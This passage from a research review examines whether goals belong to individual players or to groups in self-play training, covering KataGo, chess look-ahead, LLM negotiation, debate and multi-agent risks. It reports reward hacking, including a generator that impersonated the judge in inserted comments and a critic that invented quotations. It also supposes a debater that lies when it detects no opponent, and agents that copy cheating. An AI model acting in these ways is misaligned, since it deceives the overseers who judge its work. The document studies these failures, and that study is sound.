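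KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning help to separate its aim from its skill. In the games it lost, the estimate usually stayed above 99 percent until shortly before the end, often until one move before the adversary captured the ring. KataGo was wrong about the position, so its losing moves could still have been attempts to win. When it examined ten million positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 72 percent over 50 games. If KataGo had aimed at something other than winning, there would be no particular reason for deeper search to make it lose less often.

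"It aims to beat players like itself" thus describes KataGo's abilities better than its aims. Its search predicts the opponent's moves with its own policy, which makes an unusual opponent harder to anticipate. But its main mistake was misjudging whether the ring was safe, which is a fact about the board. A human expert learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

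KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. Later versions almost always beat the old adversary, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested newer versions of KataGo and two further repairs. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

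| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Win rate of an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

During the nine rounds, each new defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, and each new attacker beat the earlier defenders, so training was not just cycling through the same strategies. Yet a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the final defender, beat it in 81 percent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. When the defender searched 4,096 positions, the adversary won 4 percent. This adversary and the one that beat the vision transformer used new versions of the ring attack, as KataGo's developer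 confirms in the online discussion *Beyond the Board*.

After each repair, the defender could handle particular versions of the attack but still lacked a general understanding of rings, which amateurs grasp quickly. Since a different type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. An opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may never exploit a mistake both players share. The researchers suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, which would widen the player's experience without changing its payoff.

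### Looking ahead in chess

KataGo's behaviour does not establish what happens inside its network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program in the style of AlphaZero. The researchers switched off the program's search and studied only the network that proposes moves. They chose puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves.

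The study's main method, activation patching, replaces some of the values that a network computes for one position with values from another position. If the output changes a lot, the network was using the replaced information. Patching had unusually large effects at the squares where pieces would land later in the correct line. The network therefore represented future moves and used them to choose the present one, although nobody had programmed it to look ahead. The study followed only one line of play per puzzle, so it could not show that the network compares alternatives.

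Later work filled part of this gap. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied puzzles in which the right move ends up with only a small probability, and concluded that learned preferences for other moves can override the look-ahead.

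These findings partly satisfy the internal test for having a goal, because the network represents what would follow from a move and this representation affects its choice. But representing a future move doesn't identify a goal, since a network could look ahead in order to win, to capture pieces or to reach familiar kinds of position. To tell these apart, researchers would need to find out how the network ranks the positions at the end of a line of play, and change that ranking to see whether the move changes. The overridden puzzles also show that finding a planning mechanism is not enough to predict behaviour.

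### Negotiating with a copy

Much of the recent work on self-play trains language models, which can read a description of the payoff. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a negotiation game where two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player is told only its own values for the items. After exchanging messages, each privately submits a list of the items it will take. If the two lists do not add up exactly to the shared collection, both players get nothing.

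Suppose a player's items are worth X to it and the other player's items are worth Y to the other player. Liao and colleagues gave the first player the reward

R = X + λY.

With λ = 1, both players are rewarded for their combined points. With λ = 0, each is rewarded only for its own points, and with λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. For each payoff, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games. The researchers then trained the model on the dialogues with above-average rewards and repeated the cycle up to ten times.

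| | Own points only (λ = 0) | Shared total (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with a copy, before and after | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Average score with humans, before and after | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Games with a copy that ended in agreement | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |

The improvement carried over to games with humans, but it came mostly from finishing more games. The models learned to follow the rules, stopped inventing items and submitted matching lists. In games with humans under λ = 0, scores rose with more training only because more games ended in agreement, and scores within those games showed essentially no trend. After training, only 49 percent of these games reached an outcome in which neither side could gain without the other losing. A model that pursued its own points skilfully would have missed fewer such gains, so the goal "reach a valid agreement" predicts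 much of the model's behaviour as well as "get as many points as possible" does.

The payoff affected how the models talked. Their conversations grew longer when the players shared a point total, and shorter when each kept its own points. With a shared total, the models often revealed exactly what each item was worth to them. The models could have been using either change to get a high payoff, or training could have preserved it because it often accompanied one.

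With λ = −1, the models learned to submit the items that the *other* player should receive, a convention that works only between copies. Suppose the players agree that one takes the books and the other the hats. If both submit the other's share, the lists still cover everything and the game counts as an agreement. But if a human taking the books submits the books, the model submits them too, so nobody has claimed the hats and both get nothing. In preliminary tests with humans, the players failed to reach agreement in about 95 percent of games, and the models' results against GPT-4 did not improve during training.

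The negotiating model's behavior is stronger evidence of a habit suited to playing copies of itself than KataGo's defeats are. KataGo misjudged a difficult position, while the negotiating model followed a convention that contradicted its prompt. Liao and colleagues explain that few competitive games produced a positive reward, so a handful of lucky games with inverted lists could dominate the next round of training. They had also trained the model on agreements worth zero points, which reinforced any way of reaching agreement.

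### Models that set their own tasks

More recent methods often divide the work between a proposer, which invents tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model plays both roles, and nobody supplies it with tasks. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to check that it is valid and to supply the correct output. Later the model has to work out the output, the input or the program from the other two.

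*CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common formula for the proposer's reward. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer receives 1 − s, or nothing if every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns the proposer 0.875. The solver's average reward is s, so on solvable tasks one player's reward rises as the other's falls, but both receive nothing when a task is impossible. The proposer's updates favour tasks at the limit of the solver's ability, which moves as the solver learns. *CompassPlay* instead rewards the proposer for the direction in which its tasks move the solver.

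*Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to longer tasks. Its proposer explores a simulated environment, then creates a task and a check that the environment ends up in the intended state. The proposer and solver train in alternating phases, so each one's opponent stays fixed while it trains.

Self-play can improve abilities beyond the training game. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small Llama model became better at following instructions without any additional data, and improved more than models trained on data. *SPIRAL* found that rewards from text-based zero-sum games can improve a model's reasoning outside those games. *Stratagem* (2026) cautions that rewarding only the final result also teaches tricks specific to one game, so its method reinforces training examples whose reasoning looks general and adapts to the situation.

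Such transfer shows that a skill is general, but not what the model uses it for. Careful calculation helps a model win a game, satisfy a grader or answer a user's question. A model that stopped aiming to win once the game was over would calculate just as well as one that never had that aim.

### What collapses without outside checks

Running code tests a model's answers without relying on the model's own judgement. When a network judges another network, or itself, both can drift away from the task. *SPELL* (2025), a method for training models on long documents, has one model act as questioner, responder and verifier. If the verifier learns only from its own majority vote, its errors accumulate until it marks every answer as correct. Its votes then always agree, so this reward cannot distinguish correct judgements from consistent ones. *SPELL* prevents the collapse by also checking the verifier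 against fixed rules on questions with known answers.

The other roles have their own failures. The questioner may repeat questions that the responder can easily answer. The responder may produce fragments such as "The answer is" if the scoring rule gives credit for any part of the correct text. *V₁* (2026) describes a generator and a verifier that can settle on empty answers, which the verifier correctly marks as wrong for a high reward. The verifier can also give every answer a middling score to avoid large errors, so *V₁* rewards it only for confident judgements.

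Collapse is weak evidence that the group has a goal, even though two players in such a loop may look from outside as if they have agreed on an easy shared one. Each player may just be adapting to the other's latest outputs, and the empty answers leave the generator worse off by its own measure. To show that the group has a goal, an experimenter would have to disturb the loop in several ways and find that the players restore their joint reward even when this leaves one of them worse off.

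Better checks make the loop more stable. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) trained a model to write programs in the language Rust together with formal proofs that they meet their specifications. Software checked the proofs, so the model could not earn a reward for an unsound program by persuading a judge. The model improved steadily with more generated problems and more rounds. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) finds, however, that a sound reward for the proposer is not always enough, because the proposer can still shift towards tasks that strengthen a solver's false signal. Whether training then collapses depends on how many bad tasks get through the filter.

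### Changing the opponent and the payoff separately

The most informative experiment would freeze one trained player, then change its opponent and its payoff one at a time. Changing both at once would make failure hard to interpret, and retraining would test the updating process instead of the player. The results would distinguish three descriptions of a player that has the skill to succeed in the new situation:

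| What the player does | New opponent, same payoff | Same opponent, new payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the current payoff | Finds another way to succeed | Changes its play to suit the new payoff |
| Pursues the outcome that training rewarded | Finds another way to succeed | Still pursues the old outcome |
| Repeats habits that beat its training opponents | Keeps the habits and often fails | Keeps the habits |

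In Go, an experimenter could begin by changing the komi. KataGo trained with varying komi, so a frozen copy can adjust to a change. Suppose the copy's search counts only wins, not margins, and the copy has a ten-point lead that it has begun to waste. Giving the opponent nine more points leaves the board unchanged but makes every remaining point matter. If the program aims to win, it should stop wasting points. This test cannot distinguish between the first two descriptions, because training rewarded winning after the komi was counted. Reversing the rule so that the lower score wins would distinguish between them, but only if the program could detect the change.

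The negotiation game avoids this difficulty, because a language model can read the new payoff. Suppose the last item is worth 4 points to the model and 6 to its partner, who truthfully says so. Keeping the item adds 4 to the model's reward and giving it away adds 6λ, so a model that pursues the current payoff should switch from keeping to giving when λ passes 2/3. A model trained with λ = 0 that still pursues its own points would keep the item at every value of λ. The experimenter could then fix λ and replace the partner with an earlier version, a separately trained model or a human. Playing several games in a row, with the results shown after each, would let the model detect that a convention such as inverted lists no longer works.

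The experimenter would also have to check that the model can calculate both payoffs, since an arithmetic mistake could make it look as if the model were still pursuing an old aim. Even if the model switches at the right point, it may only be following its instructions. The experimenter could test this by leaving λ out of the prompt and showing the model its reward after each game. If the model still learns when to give the item away, it is responding to the payoff and not just to its instructions.

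## Which level matters for alignment

After joint training, developers usually release one player without the others. For example, people who make pictures with a GAN run only the generator. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, then has to address what the released player pursues without the opponents that shaped it. This is a strong reason to look for goals in the player. But the interaction between players also matters, because some safety methods rely on a result of the contest that no player aims at, and many systems working side by side can cause harm through their effects on one another.

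### A debater without an opponent

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training truthful systems through a contest. Two debaters, which can be copies of one network, answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Each debater's payoff is its probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum. The debate is mainly for training. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the system can answer a question and stop.

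Suppose a debater can give either an honest answer or a false one that sounds better. In training, the false answer wins 30 percent of the time, because the opponent usually exposes it, and the honest answer wins 60 percent. Without an opponent, a user accepts the false answer 90 percent of the time and the honest one 80 percent. A debater that learned to answer truthfully will give the honest answer in both settings, but one that learned to convince its listener has a reason to switch to the false one when it can detect that no opponent is present.

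The two systems behave alike in every debate, so developers cannot tell them apart from a record of honest debates. They would have to ask the system questions whose answers they already know, with no opponent present and no sign of a test. Irving and colleagues suggest that a system could also simulate a debate before it answers. This would help an honest system catch its mistakes, but a system that wants to convince people could use it to find the most convincing answer.

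### Truth as a result that neither debater needs to want

Designers of a debate want true answers, but each debater's payoff depends only on the judge's verdict. Similarly, designers of a GAN want its output to match the real data, but neither network's payoff directly measures that match. Irving and colleagues connect winning to truth by assuming that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which they call their central claim. If this is so, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

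Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge could settle a question that is too big to check directly. There are 6 primes below 16. Suppose one debater claims there are 7, and its opponent asks for the count in each half of the range. The true counts are 4 below 8 and 2 from 8 to 15, so the liar has to inflate one of them, say the second, to 3. The opponent challenges that half. The liar now claims 1 prime from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15, then 1 among 12 and 13 and 1 among 14 and 15, and finally that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check the additions and see that 15 is 3 × 5. Doubling the range adds one step, so a dispute about the primes below a million takes about 20 steps.

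Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. On its own, a judge limited to fast computations can answer only fairly easy questions. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes a mistake within its limits.

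Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a network that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate, one program argued for the true digit and another for a false one that it had to name in advance. They took turns revealing pixels, and the honest program won 88.9 percent of the time. It won only 74.4 percent of the time when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit, so the advantage of honesty depended heavily on the rules. The programs chose pixels by search, and the researchers assigned the honest role. The experiment therefore shows that honesty was a good strategy in this game, but not that training would lead players to adopt it.

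Later theory ties the designers' goal to the equilibrium of the contest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) counts a set of debate rules as successful if the answering debater gets almost all questions right in every equilibrium. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) justifies self-play training by arguing that, under suitable rules, the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger payoff. Neither argument requires that a debater value truth or that the pair have a joint goal.

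### Arguments that nobody can refute

The main theoretical objection is that a liar can hide a flaw where an honest opponent cannot find it. In the prime example, the opponent always knows which half of the range contains the lie. But in other cases, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard subclaims, and its opponent may know that one of them must be false but not which one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

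Their solution gives the debaters different jobs. A prover divides its argument into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover must pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither side can locate, the prover cannot show that any one probability is wrong, and the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win this way, on average, with not much more computation than the prover.

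The method's drawback is that it rejects some correct arguments. For example, if a proof has 100 independent steps that must all hold, and the estimator gives each step a probability of 0.99 instead of 1, the probability of the whole proof drops to about 0.37. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only questions with at least one argument whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities change slightly. For other questions, the method risks rejecting a true claim rather than accepting a false one.

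### Judges who make mistakes

A debate can also go wrong because the judge finds the worse argument more convincing. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 computer-written debates about detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known human bias, by repeating early information, committing logical fallacies, using jargon or adding length. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

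The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. The overall effect may be larger than it would be in a real debate, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not do a debater's job of pointing out the trick.

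Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate helped human judges correct false beliefs. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, so they were still wrong about four times in ten. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 percent). Groups that combined their judgements by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent after debate.

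Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers the partial explanation that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the stronger and weaker systems, but every method worked less well as the gap widened.

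### What happens when debaters train to win

The debaters in these studies of human judges had not trained to win debates, and such training could teach them to exploit a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this training on difficult mathematics problems. One Gemini model wrote a solution as the generator and argued against it as the critic. A weaker Gemini model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

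A generator trained without a critic soon learned to deceive the judge, a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Among other tricks, it inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30 percent of the way through training it did so about 90 percent of the time. The generator trained with a critic did not develop these tricks. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

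The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. That stability matters because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, where developers could not tell when to stop training. The contest preserved accuracy even though the players' payoffs always added up to one and neither payoff measured it.

Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. To look for such a cycle, Kenton and colleagues matched generators and critics from different stages of training. Both roles improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling, which rewards alone could not have shown.

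The critic's development is less reassuring. It was told to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws, but its payoff rose only when the generator lost. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. When the judge was weakened, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the generator had misread the problem. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, it wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that, without restrictions on the players, learning to exploit the judge is probably the default outcome.

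The critic exploited the judge's bias toward long critiques, as a player pursuing its own payoff would. If the pair aimed at truth, it would have treated that bias as an obstacle to overcome. The contest's results depend on the judge, so a contest that yields true answers under one judge may not do so under another.

Instructions had little lasting effect on the generator either. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first, then learned to ignore the instruction and solved the problems about as well as usual. The payoff had also overridden the critic's instruction, though that instruction was a good one. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt may be easier to override than an aim the model has already learned.

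There is again a case for examining the player when training ends. Both roles use the same parameters, so developers who release the generator also release the critic. They cannot tell from the generator's accuracy whether the critic's habits, such as inventing quotations, appear when the model works alone.

### Learning both attack and defence

Self-play safety training raises the same issue. In *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025), one language model learns to play both an attacker, which writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and a defender, which tries to answer them safely. The attacker improves along with the defender, so it keeps supplying new attacks, whereas a fixed set would become less useful as the defender learned to handle it.

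Designers want the defence and use the attacks to produce it. In an ideal equilibrium, no attack available in the game would succeed. Real training can stop well short of that, and KataGo's defeats show that a player can remain weak against strategies that never arose in its own games. Developers therefore need to freeze the defender and test it against attackers from outside the training run. They also need to test it on harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would defeat every attack but be useless.

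### Processes that do not depend on any one agent

Released systems also interact with one another. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that some of the worst outcomes could come from processes that continue no matter which agents carry them out. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to leave the group.

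In Critch's main scenario, companies adopt software that makes more profitable decisions than their managers. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and regulators lose track of what those companies are doing. For a time people enjoy cheap goods, but eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of being bypassed. These versions end the same way because competition favours faster production regardless of who automates first.

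Critch deliberately avoids calling such a process an agent, saying the term would confuse more than it helps. The process works through a control loop, in which a company that slows down loses business to those that do not. This suggests two kinds of remedy. One is to give each system strong preferences against harming people. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure and create ways for companies to cooperate. Critch considers both valuable and probably necessary.

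Critics reply that the scenario depends on ordinary misalignment. Software that really served a company's owners would not help exhaust their drinking water, and it would warn them well before that point. Competition may also be too weak to drive out companies that spend some of their income on people. Suppose most companies reinvest 99 percent of their income while one reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on people. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, that company has grown about 6,900-fold, so it has lost some of its share of the economy but is far from extinct.

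Defenders of the scenario answer that the disadvantages of oversight could be much greater early on. A board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive keeps control of the company but slows it down. If rivals stop holding such meetings, the board may tell its own system to act without consulting it. Every board might prefer that all of them slow down, yet none can do so alone without falling behind. Critics respond that alignment research tries to prevent exactly this kind of system, one that drifts away from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking.

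The critics add that aligned systems could supply much of the missing cooperation by negotiating for their owners, helping to design more cooperative successors and warning governments of the danger. Only a few governments would need to agree, since a few control most of the world's economic and military power. But a system can be loyal without being good at bargaining or judging risks. In another of Critch's scenarios, two countries set their defence systems to retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that neither wanted.

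Much of this dispute depends on how expensive it is to keep a system responsive to its owner. Aligning each system removes most of the danger if the cost is low, but if it is high, owners who know how to align their systems may still choose not to. Either way, the harm does not require the economy to have a goal. The process resists disturbance because each company has something to lose, although this resistance might look like pursuit of a goal.

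### When the group might be an agent

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems composed of people and AI, is more willing to treat groups as agents. In Filan's interview, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit describes organizations such as firms and states as agents composed of other agents, and argues that researchers lack good mathematics for handling both levels at once. Voting theories explain how members' preferences produce a group decision, but they do not easily express what it means for a corporation to want its employees to be more loyal. Market models include influence in both directions, but their participants can interact only by trading.

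A group's influence on its members matters for safety because it can change what they want. Kulveit's example is a cult whose members sincerely approve of everything it does. A survey of their preferences would show perfect agreement with the group, but not how that agreement came about. A similar problem could arise if a firm trained its AI agents to be loyal and then cited their loyalty as evidence that it served its members.

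Kulveit also thinks corporations and states could gradually shift decisions from people to AI. These organizations might survive and keep their aims while their human members lost influence. Organizations now have practical reasons to treat people well, because they depend on people's work and thinking. Kulveit compares the danger to that in countries rich in oil or diamonds, whose governments depend less on their citizens. Filan points out that Norway and Australia are resource-rich and still democracies, and Kulveit replies that good institutions may have come first.

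If the organization in this scenario has collective goals that survive the replacement of its members, aligning each new AI member to the organization would not protect the people outside it, or even the people still inside. An investigator would have to examine what those goals are and how the members can change them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) covers a wider range of dangers. It distinguishes between miscoordination, in which systems with compatible goals fail to act together, conflict between systems with different goals, and collusion against people's interests. The emergence of a new agent from a group is one of its seven risk factors, which also include selection pressures and network effects. Jørgensen and colleagues cite the paper when discussing the possibility that simple systems could accidentally form a "super-agent". They also mention that a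 group could combine individually harmless abilities to get around safeguards. Miscoordination and conflict can do harm without any common goal. Collusion comes closer to needing one, but the pricing programs kept prices high largely because each firm was protecting its own later profits.

### Harm in groups of AI agents

Groups of AI agents can do harm without any collective goal, for example through diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent tends to leave a problem for another.

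Suppose an agent working alone checks its work for mistakes 90 percent of the time. In a team of three, each agent expects the others to check, so it checks only 40 percent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody checks rises from 10 percent to about 22 percent, although no agent wants the mistakes to get through.

If the team had been pursuing an unsafe goal, naming one agent safety lead would probably not have been enough to stop it, and the other agents might have worked around the lead. The improvement fits a simpler explanation, in which each agent did less because no particular agent was responsible. To find the problem, a developer would have needed to test the agents together and look for unassigned responsibility rather than a hidden group goal.

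Jørgensen and colleagues point out that competition can also make agents use up a shared resource even though each acts rationally. In a simple model, this happens even if every agent serves its user faithfully. Suppose four users, each with their own agent, share a resource. Taking an extra unit benefits one user by 1 and harms the group by 2, spread equally over all four. The user whose agent takes a unit gains 1 and loses 0.5, so taking is worthwhile whatever the others do. If all four agents take a unit, each user gains 1 and loses 2. A single agent serving all four users would take nothing, because each unit does the group more harm than good.

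In this model, the harm comes from the lack of a common goal, so making the group more like a single agent would remove the harm. Developers who treated every sign of collective agency as a danger would rule out this remedy. But the same unity would help a group of sellers keep prices high, so whether unity is good depends on whose interests the common goal includes.

Bad habits could also spread through a group. Suppose that an agent rarely cheats when it works alone but tends to copy whatever its teammates get away with. One successful cheat could then pass from agent to agent without serving any purpose of the population. The tendency to copy would still be a fact about the individual player, but it would show only around other agents, so the player could pass every test alone and still fail once it saw what its teammates do.

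An experimenter could test for this tendency by showing some agents a teammate that cheats successfully and others a teammate that works honestly, then comparing how often each group cheats. Finding that cheaters often work alongside other cheaters would be weaker evidence, because agents that work together may share something else, such as a task that is easy to cheat on.

Agents in a group can fail together even without influencing one another. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that similar agents can all make the same mistake on the same unusual case. Suppose three agents check a piece of work and each misses 10 percent of errors. All three will miss one error in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they are copies that miss the same errors. When this happens, every checker confidently approves the work, so a supervisor might wrongly conclude that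 the work is sound or that the agents conspired.

### Where to look in four cases

If developers release one trained player, they should examine that player. The most useful tests remove its training opponents, introduce unfamiliar ones and change the payoff in a way the player can detect. If one network learned several roles, the tests should cover all of them, including those users are not expected to need. Whether the joint training process had a potential function matters little once training has stopped.

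When training continues, the updating processes matter too, because they can replace the aims a test has just found. A test of the debate critic early in training would have found a player that often conceded. Developers need to save earlier versions, match them against later ones and repeat behavioural tests as the opponents change. They should also work out what each update rewards against the current opponents. If the joint process has a potential function, developers can use it to tell where training is heading, but not whether the result will be good for anyone.

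When a contest such as debate is used as a tool, its designers should first examine the players, rules and judge together. They can run the contest on questions with known answers, then weaken the judge or change the rules to find out when the correct answer stops winning. They don't need to show that either debater values truth. But if they later release a debater to answer questions alone, the contest's safeguards no longer apply, so they have to examine the debater too.

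In a population of agents, an investigator should start with the interactions: what the agents compete for, what they see one another do, how similar they are and who is responsible for stopping a mistake. Individual agents still need to be tested, both alone and in groups. Looking for a collective goal is worthwhile if the group keeps restoring the same result after disturbances, even when this harms its own members, and if treating the group as one agent predicts this better than the members' separate aims do. An organization that keeps the same aims after replacing its people would be a candidate, unlike a team in which everyone assumes that somebody else has checked the work.
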